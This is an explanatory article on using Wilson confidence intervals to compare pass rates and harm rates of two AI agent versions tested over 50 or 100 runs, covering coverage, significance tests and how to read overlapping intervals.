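# Wilson confidence intervals for comparing pass rates and harm rates at 50 and 100 runs

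## What does a pass rate from 50 or 100 runs tell us?

A pass rate is the share of test runs that an AI system completes successfully. To choose between two versions of a system, developers run each one repeatedly on the same kind of task, grade every run, and compare the pass rates and harm rates. With 50 or 100 runs per version, chance alone can move each rate by about ten percentage points in either direction, so a gap between the versions may not reflect a real difference. Confidence intervals quantify that uncertainty. Statisticians often recommend the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, for rates from small samples.

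Evaluators often leave out the uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) called for error bars in language-model testing when question-and-answer tests rarely included them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

### Runs, arms and cells

Suppose a developer has rewritten an AI agent's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before every task) and wants to know whether the new prompt is better. The developer runs the agent 50 times with the old prompt, version A, and 50 times with the new one, version B. The counts are invented, and later sections reuse them.

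| | Runs | Passes | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A (old prompt) | 50 | 30 (60%) | 0 (0%) |
| Version B (new prompt) | 50 | 40 (80%) | 5 (10%) |

A run is one attempt at a task, from a fresh start to a graded result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial" and calls the logic that scores it a "grader". An arm is one of the two versions under comparison. A cell holds all the runs of one arm under one fixed condition, with the same model, tools, settings and mix of tasks, and n is the number of runs in a cell. The example has two arms and two cells of n = 50; if the developer also tested both prompts in a second language, there would be four cells. Passing and harm are judged separately, so the same run can count towards both rates. For example, an agent might complete a booking but email the customer's card details to a stranger along the way.

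The percentages in the table are observed rates. The developer wants the true rates, meaning the shares that endless runs under the same conditions would give. "The same conditions" can mean the test's fixed set of questions or the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates performance on the two. An evaluator has to choose between them before computing anything, because the uncertainty differs.

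### Why the cells are so small

Cost is the main reason evaluations are this small. An agent may take many turns to finish a task, calling tools and changing files or databases, and then someone or something has to grade the result. The tasks are also expensive to produce. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the example of CUAD, a dataset for understanding contracts. Law students and experienced attorneys worked on the labels for its 510 documents, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. The dataset covers 25 contract types, with an average of about 20 documents each.

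Their other examples are also small. FrontierMath had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. MLE-bench consists of 75 machine-learning competitions, LiveBench averaged 55 examples per task, and the AIME mathematics competition has 15 problems. Older benchmarks with thousands of questions avoid this difficulty, but Bowyer and colleagues point out that they tend to cover simpler material that many models have already mastered. Even with a large benchmark, reporting a separate result for each subtask quickly reduces the number of questions behind each result.

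Anthropic tells development teams that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a great start, because early changes to an agent often have large effects, which take few samples to detect. It also warns that mature agents may need larger tests to reveal smaller effects. Whether 50 runs are enough therefore depends on how small a difference the developer needs to detect.

### The binomial model

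To get from an observed rate to a statement about the true one, an evaluator needs a model of how the runs produce their counts. The usual choice is the binomial model. If every run passes with probability p, the chance of exactly k passes in n runs is

P(k passes) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs pass. For a system with a true pass rate of 70%, the most likely result of 50 runs is 35 passes. Even so, the formula gives that exact count a probability of only about 12%. The other 88% of cells would show an observed rate different from the true one.

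The first of the model's three assumptions is that each run has two outcomes. Evaluators who award partial credit must first decide what score counts as a pass. The binomial calculation also uses whatever outcome the grader records, right or wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better solution for the user than the test's designers had foreseen, but the evaluation scored it as a failure.

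The model also assumes that p is the same for every run in the cell. But tasks differ in difficulty, and an agent may succeed 90% of the time on one and 50% on another. The assumption still holds if each run draws its task at random from one pool, because every run then has the same chance of passing before its task is drawn. If the developer instead uses a fixed list of tasks and wants to know only the rate on that list, the ordinary calculation overstates the uncertainty. In NIST's own comparison, the simple method gave wider intervals than necessary for performance on a fixed benchmark.

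The last assumption is that the runs are independent, meaning that once p is known, one run's result doesn't help predict another's. Repeated attempts at the same few tasks can violate this assumption, and 100 runs may then provide much less information than 100 independent runs would.

### How far an observed rate strays

Score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. A single run then has mean p and variance p(1 − p), where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Variances of independent runs add up, so the number of passes in n runs has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one:

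standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.7 and n = 50, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points. When n is large enough, observed rates follow an approximately bell-shaped curve, by the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper). About 95% of such a curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so a system with a true pass rate of 70% will usually score between about 57% and 83% on 50 runs, and between about 61% and 79% on 100.

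| True rate | Standard error, 50 runs | Usual range, 50 runs | Standard error, 100 runs | Usual range, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 points | 2–18% | 3.0 points | 4–16% |
| 50% | 7.1 points | 36–64% | 5.0 points | 40–60% |
| 70% | 6.5 points | 57–83% | 4.6 points | 61–79% |
| 90% | 4.2 points | 82–98% | 3.0 points | 84–96% |

Doubling the number of runs from 50 to 100 narrows the uncertainty in a pass rate by only about 29%, because the standard error shrinks by a factor of √2. Each extra run adds random error as well as information. These errors partly cancel, so the expected error in the number of passes grows in proportion to √n, while the number of passes itself grows in proportion to n. Halving the uncertainty of 50 runs takes 200 runs in total.

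The same arithmetic applies when each run yields a score instead of a pass or a fail, so detecting half the difference takes four times as many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

The true rate p is unknown, so evaluators commonly use the observed rate instead. That gives standard errors of 6.9 points for A's pass rate and 5.7 for B's. For A's harm rate it gives zero, because none of the 50 runs caused harm, but 50 clean runs don't prove that the old prompt can't cause harm. This is one reason to prefer Wilson's formula.

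### P-values, significance and power

Suppose a colleague claims that version A's true pass rate is 75%. At that rate, the standard error for 50 runs would be 6.1 points, so the observed 60% is about 2.4 standard errors below the claim. If the claim and every other assumption in the model were true, about 1.4% of cells would have a result at least that far from 75%, in either direction. This probability is called the p-value. A claim of 70% fits the observed result better, with a p-value of 0.12.

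Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a small p-value does not identify which assumption is wrong. The 1.4% might mean that the colleague is mistaken, that the runs were not independent, or that somebody picked this cell out of several because it looked striking. The 1.4% is also not the probability that the colleague's claim is true, because the calculation assumes that the claim is true.

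An evaluator rejects a claim when its p-value falls below the significance level, conventionally 0.05. The evaluator should fix this level before seeing the data. Then, if the test's assumptions hold, about 5% of many tests of true claims will end in a false rejection at the 0.05 level. An evaluator comparing two versions usually tests the null hypothesis that both have the same true rate.

A test can also miss a difference that exists. Power is the chance that a test detects a true difference of a stated size, and it too is used in planning. Suppose the developer knows from thousands of earlier runs that an old prompt passes 70% of the time, and that a new prompt truly passes 80%. On 50 runs, the new prompt needs at least 42 passes for the test to reject a true rate of 70% at the 0.05 level, and a prompt with a true rate of 80% reaches 42 only about 31% of the time. On 100 runs it needs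 at least 79 passes, and the power rises to about 65%. If the new prompt's true rate were 90%, the test would detect the difference about 94% of the time with 50 runs.

These figures support Anthropic's advice for large effects, but that advice has a limit, because at n = 50 a real improvement of ten points would go undetected in more than two out of three attempts. The figures also overstate the chance of detecting an improvement, because they treat the old rate as known, whereas in the running example both rates come from small cells.

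### What a 95% confidence interval means

Each test checks one claimed rate. An evaluator could test every rate from 0% to 100% and keep those with a p-value above 0.05. For version A, the rates kept would include 70% but not 75%. Together, the rates kept form a 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data. With the test used above, the result is the Wilson interval, which for 30 passes in 50 runs extends from about 46% to 72%.

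The "95%" refers to coverage, which is how often a method's intervals contain the true value over repeated experiments. For a system whose true rate is again 70%, the Wilson interval from a cell of 50 runs contains 70% whenever the cell has between 29 and 41 passes. The binomial probability of a count in that range is about 96%, so the actual coverage here is within a point of 95%.

Some methods produce 95% intervals that contain the true rate less than 95% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods by simulation. They drew 100 true rates at random, generated 200 artificial datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval (the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time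 instead of 5%. The simulated questions were generated independently, so the shortfall came from the method alone.

The 95% describes how reliably the method produces intervals that contain the true rate, but it is commonly misread as the probability that one particular interval contains it. Under that misreading, version A's true pass rate has a 95% probability of lying between 46% and 72%. But the true rate is fixed, and so is the interval once the runs are over, so the interval either contains the true rate or does not. Suppose that a system with a true rate of 70% is unlucky and passes only 27 of 50 runs. Its 95% Wilson interval extends from 40% to 67%, so it has no chance of containing the true rate. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes the mistake to confusing what an evaluator knows before seeing the data (that the method will probably succeed) with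 what the evaluator knows afterwards about one particular result.

Training seems to do little to stop people misreading confidence intervals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret these statistics. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a confidence interval, all of which the study's designers considered false. Only about 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference. This result probably overstates the confusion somewhat, because one of the statements was that a reader can be "95% confident" that the true mean lies within the reported limits, and the term "confidence interval" itself invites that wording. Other researchers have also criticised the questionnaire. Still, in two later Chinese samples,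 about nine in ten participants accepted at least one false statement.

Greenland and colleagues explain that giving a probability for the true rate requires a prior distribution, an assumption about how plausible each rate was before the runs. The resulting range is a Bayesian credible interval. If the evaluator assumes every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, the 95% credible interval for version A is about 46% to 72%, which matches the Wilson interval to the nearest percentage point. However, only an evaluator who accepts that prior can say that the true rate lies in this range with 95% probability.

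## How is the Wilson interval computed, and why prefer it?

Some algebra turns the test of a claimed rate into a formula for the two ends of the Wilson interval. Using this formula is faster than testing every claimed rate in turn, and it takes only a few steps on a calculator. At 50 or 100 runs, it gives more reliable intervals than the textbook method.

### From the score test to the formula

The test measures how far the observed rate, written p̂, lies from a claimed rate p, counted in standard errors:

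(p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the evaluator rejects the claim at the 0.05 level. This test, called the score test, uses the standard error that would hold if the claim were true, so the standard error changes from claim to claim. The Wald test instead calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which gives the textbook Wald interval of p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

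The ends of the Wilson interval are the two claimed rates that lie exactly z = 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate. Setting the expression above equal to ±z and squaring both sides gives

(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n.

Only p is unknown. Multiplying out and collecting the terms gives a quadratic equation:

(1 + z²/n)p² − (2p̂ + z²/n)p + p̂² = 0.

The standard formula for quadratics then gives the two solutions:

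p = [p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The minus sign gives the lower limit and the plus sign the upper limit. The score test accepts exactly the rates between these limits. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, write that Edwin Wilson was apparently the first to discuss this interval, in a 1927 paper. They proposed naming it after him, partly because his paper preceded Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's famous articles on confidence intervals.

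### Version B's pass rate, worked in full

For calculation by hand, it is easier to work with the number of passes, x, than with the rate. The same formula then splits into a centre and a half-width:

centre = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²),

half-width = z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4).

Version B passed 40 of 50 runs, and z² is 3.84. The centre is (40 + 1.92)/(50 + 3.84) = 41.92/53.84, or 77.9%. The half-width is (1.96/53.84) × √(40 × 10/50 + 0.96) = (1.96/53.84) × √8.96, or 10.9 points. The interval extends from 67.0% to 88.8%.

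The lower limit is 13.0 points below the observed 80%, but the upper limit is only 8.8 points above it. The distances differ because each is 1.96 standard errors, and the standard error depends on the true rate. It would be 6.7 points if the true rate were 67.0% and 4.5 points if it were 88.8%.

| Result | Observed rate | Centre | 95% Wilson interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 59.3% | 46.2–72.4% | 26.2 points |
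| 40 of 50 | 80% | 77.9% | 67.0–88.8% | 21.8 points |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 59.6% | 50.2–69.1% | 18.9 points |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 78.9% | 71.1–86.7% | 15.5 points |
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 12.9% | 4.3–21.4% | 17.0 points |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 11.5% | 5.5–17.4% | 11.9 points |
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 3.6% | 0–7.1% | 7.1 points |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 1.8% | 0–3.7% | 3.7 points |

Each row describes only one version, so deciding whether two versions differ takes another calculation. SciPy, a free Python library, computes the same intervals with `binomtest(40, 50).proportion_ci(method="wilson")`.

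In every row the centre lies between the observed rate and 50%. As Agresti and Coull show, it is a weighted average of the two, in which 50% has a weight of z²/(n + z²). That weight is 7.1% at n = 50 and 3.7% at n = 100. The centre is almost the same as the rate you would get after adding two passes and two failures to the data. When the observed rate is above 50%, the centre is lower because lower claimed rates have larger standard errors, so the test accepts them at a greater distance from the observed rate. The reverse holds below 50%. The shift doesn't depend on assuming that systems tend to pass half the time. The observed rate is still the best summary of what happened, so an evaluator would report version B as "80% (95% interval 67.0% to 88.8%)" and leave the centre out.

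With no harmful outcomes, the Wilson interval extends from 0 to z²/(n + z²). Doubling the runs from 50 to 100 then nearly halves its width, but narrows the interval for a 60% pass rate by only 28%.

### Where the Wald interval fails

The Wald interval computes the standard error as if the observed rate were the true one. Version B had five harmful outcomes in 50 runs, an observed rate of 10%. The standard error at that rate is 4.2 points, so the Wald interval runs from 1.7% to 18.3% and excludes a true harm rate of 20%. But if the true rate were 20%, the standard error would be 5.7 points, and the observed 10% would be only 1.8 standard errors away. An exact binomial calculation also shows that 20% is still plausible, because a system with that harm rate produces five or fewer harmful outcomes in about 5% of 50-run cells, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval usually allows on each side.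 The Wilson interval runs from 4.3% to 21.4% and includes 20%.

The Wald interval fails more obviously at smaller counts. With one to three harmful outcomes, in either 50 or 100 runs, its lower limit is below zero. With none, the interval has no width, so version A's harm rate would appear to be exactly 0%. If the true harm rate were 1%, about 60% of cells with 50 runs would contain no harm, and the Wald interval would miss the true rate in every one of them. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use. Because of the zero-width problem, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on agents that operate phones and computers, adopts the Wilson interval for each test configuration.

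The Wald interval misses the true rate too often mainly because it is centred on the observed rate, which may itself be extreme. Width is a less important difference between the two intervals. Agresti and Coull show that for observed rates between 15% and 85%, the Wilson interval is narrower than the Wald interval at any number of runs. For version B's pass rate, the Wilson interval is 21.8 points wide and the Wald interval is 22.2.

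Many textbooks try to limit this problem with a rule of thumb, such as requiring at least five or ten expected passes and as many expected failures. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, collected such rules from 11 popular textbooks and found them unreliable. With 40 runs and a true rate of 50%, a system has 20 expected passes and 20 expected failures, yet the nominal 95% Wald interval contains the true rate only 91.9% of the time. Coverage can also fall with more runs. At a true rate of 20%, it is 94.6% with 30 runs and 92.8% with 98.

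Coverage jumps as the true rate changes because a count must be a whole number. For 100 runs, Brown and colleagues calculated a Wald coverage of 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6%, but only 91.1% at 10.7%. The difference arises because six harmful outcomes in 100 runs give a Wald interval ending at 10.65%, which includes the first rate and excludes the second. A system with a true rate near 10.7% produces exactly six harmful outcomes about 4% of the time, so coverage drops by about that much. Every method that assigns one fixed interval to each count, including Wilson's, has some of these jumps, but they matter less when coverage stays close to 95%.

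### The other candidates

The Agresti-Coull interval applies the simple Wald formula to adjusted data. The evaluator adds two passes and two failures, computes the new rate, and takes 1.96 standard errors on either side. For version B's pass rate, this means using 42 passes in 54 runs. A slightly more precise version adds z²/2, or 1.92, of each instead of two, which gives exactly the same centre as Wilson's method and a slightly wider interval.

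Statisticians often call the Clopper-Pearson interval "exact" because it uses binomial probabilities directly instead of the bell-curve approximation. Its lower limit for 40 passes is the true rate at which 40 or more passes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which 40 or fewer would have a 2.5% chance.

The Bayesian credible interval in section 1 uses a uniform prior, which means that every rate is considered equally plausible before the runs. After the runs, the evaluator's beliefs about the rate follow a beta distribution (a distribution over values from 0 to 1) with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1. The 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, which changes the parameters to x + ½ and n − x + ½.

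| Method | 40 passes in 50 | 5 harmful outcomes in 50 | 0 harmful outcomes in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 68.9–91.1% | 1.7–18.3% | 0–0% |
| Wilson | 67.0–88.8% | 4.3–21.4% | 0–7.1% |
| Agresti-Coull | 66.8–88.9% | 3.9–21.8% | −1.4–8.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 66.3–90.0% | 3.3–21.8% | 0–7.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 66.9–88.7% | 4.4–21.4% | 0.0–7.0% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 67.4–89.2% | 3.9–20.5% | 0–4.9% |

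For the pass rate, all the methods except Wald agree to within about one percentage point, so an evaluator who already uses one of them has little reason to switch. In the last column, the Agresti-Coull interval includes impossible negative rates, which an evaluator would cut off at zero. The Jeffreys upper limit of 4.9% is uncomfortably low, because a system with a true harm rate of 5% has nearly an 8% chance of producing no harm in 50 runs, and the interval would then miss the true rate. Brown and colleagues recommend replacing that limit with the Clopper-Pearson one, which here is 7.1%.

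### How often each interval contains the true rate

Agresti and Coull calculated coverage for every true rate from 0% to 100% and averaged the results, giving each rate equal weight. They also measured how far coverage typically differed from 95% (the root-mean-square distance).

| Method | Average coverage, n = 50 | Typical distance from 95%, n = 50 | Average coverage, n = 100 | Typical distance from 95%, n = 100 |
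|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 90.1% | 13.3 points | 92.2% | 9.4 points |
| Wilson | 95.2% | 1.2 points | 95.1% | 0.8 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | 96.9% | 2.2 points | 96.5% | 1.7 points |

A method's average coverage can be close to 95% even if its coverage is far too high at some true rates and far too low at others, so the typical distance from 95% matters. At n = 50, Wilson's coverage was between 93% and 97% for 94% of true rates. Clopper-Pearson's was in that range for only 62% of them, because it often exceeded 97%.

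The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, described in section 1, give the same ranking. Their Wald coverage of 92.5% at 100 questions is close to the 92.2% average that Agresti and Coull calculated. The Wilson interval and the uniform-prior Bayesian interval stayed near the stated level even for the smaller datasets, while Clopper-Pearson was wider than necessary. The bootstrap, another popular method, also fell short. It draws many new samples from the observed results and uses the spread of their averages as the interval, so, like the Wald interval, it has no width when every run has the same outcome.

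Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from a uniform distribution, which is the prior the Bayesian interval assumes, so that interval was guaranteed good average coverage. The Wilson interval does not use a prior, so its result is more informative.

The Wald interval also performed poorly in more recent simulations. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) tested samples of 10 to 250 with true rates from 50% to 95%, the range in which language models that classify text often score. For high rates and fewer than 50 cases, Wald coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or lower. Anglin considers Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson all reasonable, but prefers Agresti-Coull for its simplicity.

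Brown and colleagues also lean towards Agresti-Coull for more than 40 runs, because they consider it comparable to Wilson and Jeffreys at that size and easier to present. They recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for smaller samples. *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020), a NIST technical note, likewise finds little difference among the three above 40 runs. But in a comment printed with Brown and colleagues' paper, Agresti and Coull wrote that they preferred the Wilson interval for statistical practice and kept their own for elementary teaching. Wilson is a sensible default for pass rates at 50 or 100 runs because software removes most of the advantage of a simpler formula and Wilson's limits always stay between 0% and 100%.

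### Very rare and very common outcomes

The Wilson interval's coverage can fall well below 95% when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. Suppose that a system's true harm rate is 0.35%, or about one run in 290. In 84% of cells with 50 runs, nothing harmful happens, and the interval of 0 to 7.1% contains the true rate. The other 16% have at least one harmful outcome. The interval for one harmful outcome in 50 starts at 0.354%, just above the true rate, and the intervals for larger counts start higher still, so none of them contain it. Coverage is therefore about 84%. With 100 runs, coverage drops to about the same level when the true rate is just below 0.18%.

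Once the true rate reaches 0.36%, the interval for one harmful outcome includes it, and coverage at n = 50 jumps to almost 99%. Coverage then falls to a second, shallower low of 89% just below a true rate of 1.1%. With more runs, these lows occur at true rates closer to zero but don't become shallower. Brown and colleagues show that the deepest one stays at 83.8% however large n becomes.

This low coverage is much more likely to affect estimates of rare harms than estimates of pass rates. Agresti and Coull point out that coverage is below 90% for only 0.3% of all true rates at n = 50, and 0.2% at n = 100. But those percentages give equal weight to every rate from 0% to 100%, and developers hope for harm rates very close to zero. At the point of lowest coverage, every interval that misses lies entirely above the true harm rate, so the evaluator would overstate the risk in those cases.

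The problem affects a wider range of rates when cells are very small. D'Oro and colleagues write that the Wilson interval has near-nominal coverage with as few as three runs, even for extreme observed rates. The interval does perform well in tiny samples on average over all rates, but its coverage is low at some ordinary pass rates. With three runs and a true rate of 6% or 94%, the same calculation gives coverage of only 83%.

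A small correction fixes the worst undercoverage. When there is exactly one harmful outcome, Agresti and Coull suggest replacing the lower limit with −ln(0.95)/n, which is 0.10% for 50 runs instead of 0.35%. In large samples this raises the minimum coverage from about 84% to 89.5%. Brown and colleagues make the same change and extend it to counts of two and, in larger samples, three. These corrections don't change the upper limit, which is usually the more important one for judging how harmful a system might be.

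### When 95% must be a minimum

The Wilson interval is unsuitable when a decision requires guaranteed coverage, such as when a developer has promised a customer or regulator that its intervals will contain the true harm rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Wilson coverage is close to 95% on average but lower at some true rates. The Clopper-Pearson interval meets the requirement because its coverage is never below 95% at any true rate.

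Agresti and Coull argue that most people who use intervals care about average performance across many problems, so a narrower interval whose coverage is usually close to 95% serves them better. Brown and colleagues call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on coverage of at least 95% in every case. Even then, they say, other exact methods do better, such as one that Colin Blyth and Harold Still published in 1983. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that exact intervals remained abundant in applied work long after methodologists had judged them too conservative.

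At 50 runs, the Clopper-Pearson interval is only about 9% wider than Wilson's, both for 40 passes and for five harmful outcomes. Clopper-Pearson would need nearly 60 runs to match the width of version B's Wilson interval for its pass rate at 50 runs. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, report a much larger difference, with Clopper-Pearson needing about 40% more runs than Wilson. For a true rate of 10% and a margin of error of four points, they give about 300 runs for Clopper-Pearson and 220 for Wilson. However, if the margin means half the interval's total width, about 240 runs are enough for Clopper-Pearson, so the 40% figure depends on how the margin is defined.

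For rare harms, Clopper-Pearson's guaranteed coverage makes even less difference to the upper limit. With one harmful outcome in 50 runs, the upper limit is 10.5% by Wilson's method and 10.6% by Clopper-Pearson. With none in 100 runs, Clopper-Pearson gives the slightly lower limit, 3.6% against 3.7%. A developer who needs to bound a harm rate can therefore use Clopper-Pearson with almost no increase in the upper limit. Its guarantee depends on the binomial model, so the runs must be independent.

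## When do two Wilson intervals separate, and what does overlap mean?

The Wilson intervals for the two pass rates, 46.2–72.4% for version A and 67.0–88.8% for version B, overlap between 67.0% and 72.4%. The difference between the two prompts is still significant (p = 0.029 in a standard test), though many readers would take the overlap to mean it isn't. Two pass rates must be further apart for their intervals to separate (have no value in common) than for their difference to be significant.

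### Why separation needs a larger gap

If two observed rates each have a standard error of s, their textbook intervals each extend 1.96s to either side. The intervals separate only when the rates differ by more than 3.92s, the sum of the two half-widths.

A test of the difference divides the gap by its standard error. Variances of independent cells add, so the gap has variance s² + s² = 2s² and a standard error of √2 × s, or about 1.41s. The intervals separate when the gap reaches 3.92s, which is 2.77 standard errors of the difference, while significance at the 0.05 level takes only 1.96. Two intervals that just touch therefore correspond to a p-value of about 0.006.

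Adding the half-widths assumes that both cells erred by the full 1.96 standard errors in opposite directions, which rarely happens when the errors are independent. *On The Misuse Of Confidence Intervals For Two Means* (Ryan and Leadbetter, 2002) gives the general condition for two proportions with standard errors s₁ and s₂. Rounding 1.96 to 2, the intervals separate when the gap between the proportions exceeds about 2(s₁ + s₂), and the difference is significant when the gap exceeds about 2√(s₁² + s₂²). The first threshold is always larger, because (s₁ + s₂)² exceeds s₁² + s₂² by 2s₁s₂. So the difference between two independent cells is significant if their intervals separate, and it can still be significant if they overlap.

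In the running example, the standard errors are 6.9 and 5.7 points. The observed gap of 20 points is more than the 17.5 needed for significance but less than the 24.7 needed for textbook intervals to separate. Wilson intervals behave the same way, except that the gap is measured between their centres. The centres are 18.6 points apart and the half-widths add up to 24.0, so they overlap too.

### Thresholds at 50 and 100 runs

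The p-values below come from the pooled z-test, which estimates one shared pass rate from both cells and uses it to calculate the standard error of the gap. Exact tests are somewhat stricter. The first four rows show the smallest gaps that reach significance or separate the intervals when the two rates are placed evenly around 50%.

| Passes | Observed gap | 95% Wilson intervals | Overlap? | p-value |
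|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 of 50 | 20 points | 27.6–53.8% and 46.2–72.4% | Yes | 0.046 |
| 18 and 32 of 50 | 28 points | 24.1–49.9% and 50.1–75.9% | No | 0.005 |
| 43 and 57 of 100 | 14 points | 33.7–52.8% and 47.2–66.3% | Yes | 0.048 |
| 40 and 60 of 100 | 20 points | 30.9–49.8% and 50.2–69.1% | No | 0.005 |
| 30 and 40 of 50 | 20 points | 46.2–72.4% and 67.0–88.8% | Yes | 0.029 |
| 60 and 80 of 100 | 20 points | 50.2–69.1% and 71.1–86.7% | No | 0.002 |

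A gap of 20 points around 50% becomes significant at 50 runs per version and separates the intervals at 100. In general, the same observed gap needs about twice as many runs to separate the intervals as to become significant, because separation takes √2 times as many standard errors and standard errors shrink with √n.

The differences in rates needed for significance and for separate intervals both shrink as the rates move away from 50%, because the standard errors shrink. If version A passes 30 of 50 runs, version B needs 40 passes for a significant difference and 43 for separate intervals. If A passes 60 of 100, B needs 74 and 79 passes, respectively.

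The last two rows show the running example at both sizes. With 50 runs per version, the intervals overlap by 5.4 points. If the developer had made 100 runs of each version and seen the same two rates, the intervals would be 2.1 points apart. The observed improvement is 20 points in both cases, but its standard error is 9.2 points with 50 runs and 6.5 with 100, so the improvement rises from 2.2 standard errors to 3.1. The larger test gives stronger evidence that the prompts differ, but no evidence that the difference is larger.

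For the same reason, separate intervals don't show that a difference is large. With 10,000 runs per version, intervals near 50% would separate at a gap of about two points, which might not justify changing a prompt.

### How to read an overlap

Every rate in the overlap is compatible with each version's result taken alone. A true pass rate of 70%, for example, fits version A's 30 passes and version B's 40 equally well. But if both versions had a true rate of 70%, A would have come out ten points too low and B ten points too high. Either error alone would be unremarkable, but the test of the difference combines them and gives a p-value of 0.029.

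The mistaken belief that overlap rules out significance has been common in medical research. Schenker and Gentleman (2001) found more than 60 articles in health science journals that had treated the point where two 95% intervals touch as the boundary of significance. Wolfe and Hanley (2002) published a correction in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* subtitled "When 1 plus 1 doesn't make 2". Two equal standard errors combine to about 1.41 times one of them, not 2 times. A recent guide for ecologists, *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, still lists this mistake among false interpretations to avoid. Ryan and Leadbetter suspect that people know separate intervals imply significance and wrongly infer that overlapping intervals imply its absence.

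Ryan and Leadbetter give an example from a survey of Texas schoolchildren about bicycle helmets. About 67% of the younger pupils and 42% of the older ones agreed that students must wear helmets. The lower limit for the younger group was 59.0% and the upper limit for the older group was 59.3%, so the intervals overlapped by 0.3 points even though the difference was significant (p = 0.0099). They also calculated that, for observed rates of 65% and 40% in groups of equal size, the difference is significant but the textbook intervals still overlap when each group has 30 to 57 people. An evaluation with 50 runs per version falls inside that range, and one with 100 runs is well above it.

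*Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2009) offers a better way to read such charts. An arm is the distance from an observed rate to one end of its interval. Two independent 95% intervals indicate a p-value of 0.05 or less when they overlap by no more than about half the average length of the two overlapping arms. If they only touch, the p-value is 0.01 or less. Version A's upper arm is 12.4 points long and version B's lower arm is 13.0, so their overlap of 5.4 points is about 0.43 of the average arm, and the rule correctly indicates significance.

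Cumming tested the rule on pairs of proportions, using Wilson intervals and group sizes from 2 to 100,000. When the intervals overlapped by half an arm, the p-value was between 0.025 and 0.05 in almost every case, and when they touched, it was between 0.004 and 0.01. The rule failed when one overlapping arm was more than about twice as long as the other. It can also mislead when counts are very small. For the harm rates in the running example, the rule indicates a significant difference, but an exact test gives a p-value of 0.056.

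If one version's observed rate lies inside the other's 95% interval, the difference between two independent cells isn't significant at the 0.05 level, because the gap is smaller than 1.96 standard errors of one rate, and the standard error of the difference is larger than that of either rate. If the intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant. If they overlap but neither contains the other's observed rate, the difference may or may not be significant, and an evaluator with access to the counts should run a significance test.

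All of this assumes that the chart shows 95% intervals, but many charts show bars that extend one standard error to each side. When two such bars of equal length just touch, the p-value is about 0.16, so a small gap between them does not indicate a significant difference. Cumming's rule for these bars requires a gap of at least one standard error. A reader who mistakes them for 95% intervals will see differences that the data hardly support.

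### Drawing 83% intervals instead

A chart can also be designed so that touching intervals do mark the 0.05 level. Suppose both rates have standard error s, and each interval extends c standard errors either side of its rate. The intervals touch when the rates differ by 2cs, and the difference becomes significant at 1.96 × √2 × s. Setting these equal gives c = 1.39. Since 83.4% of a normal distribution lies within 1.39 standard errors of its centre, these are 83.4% confidence intervals.

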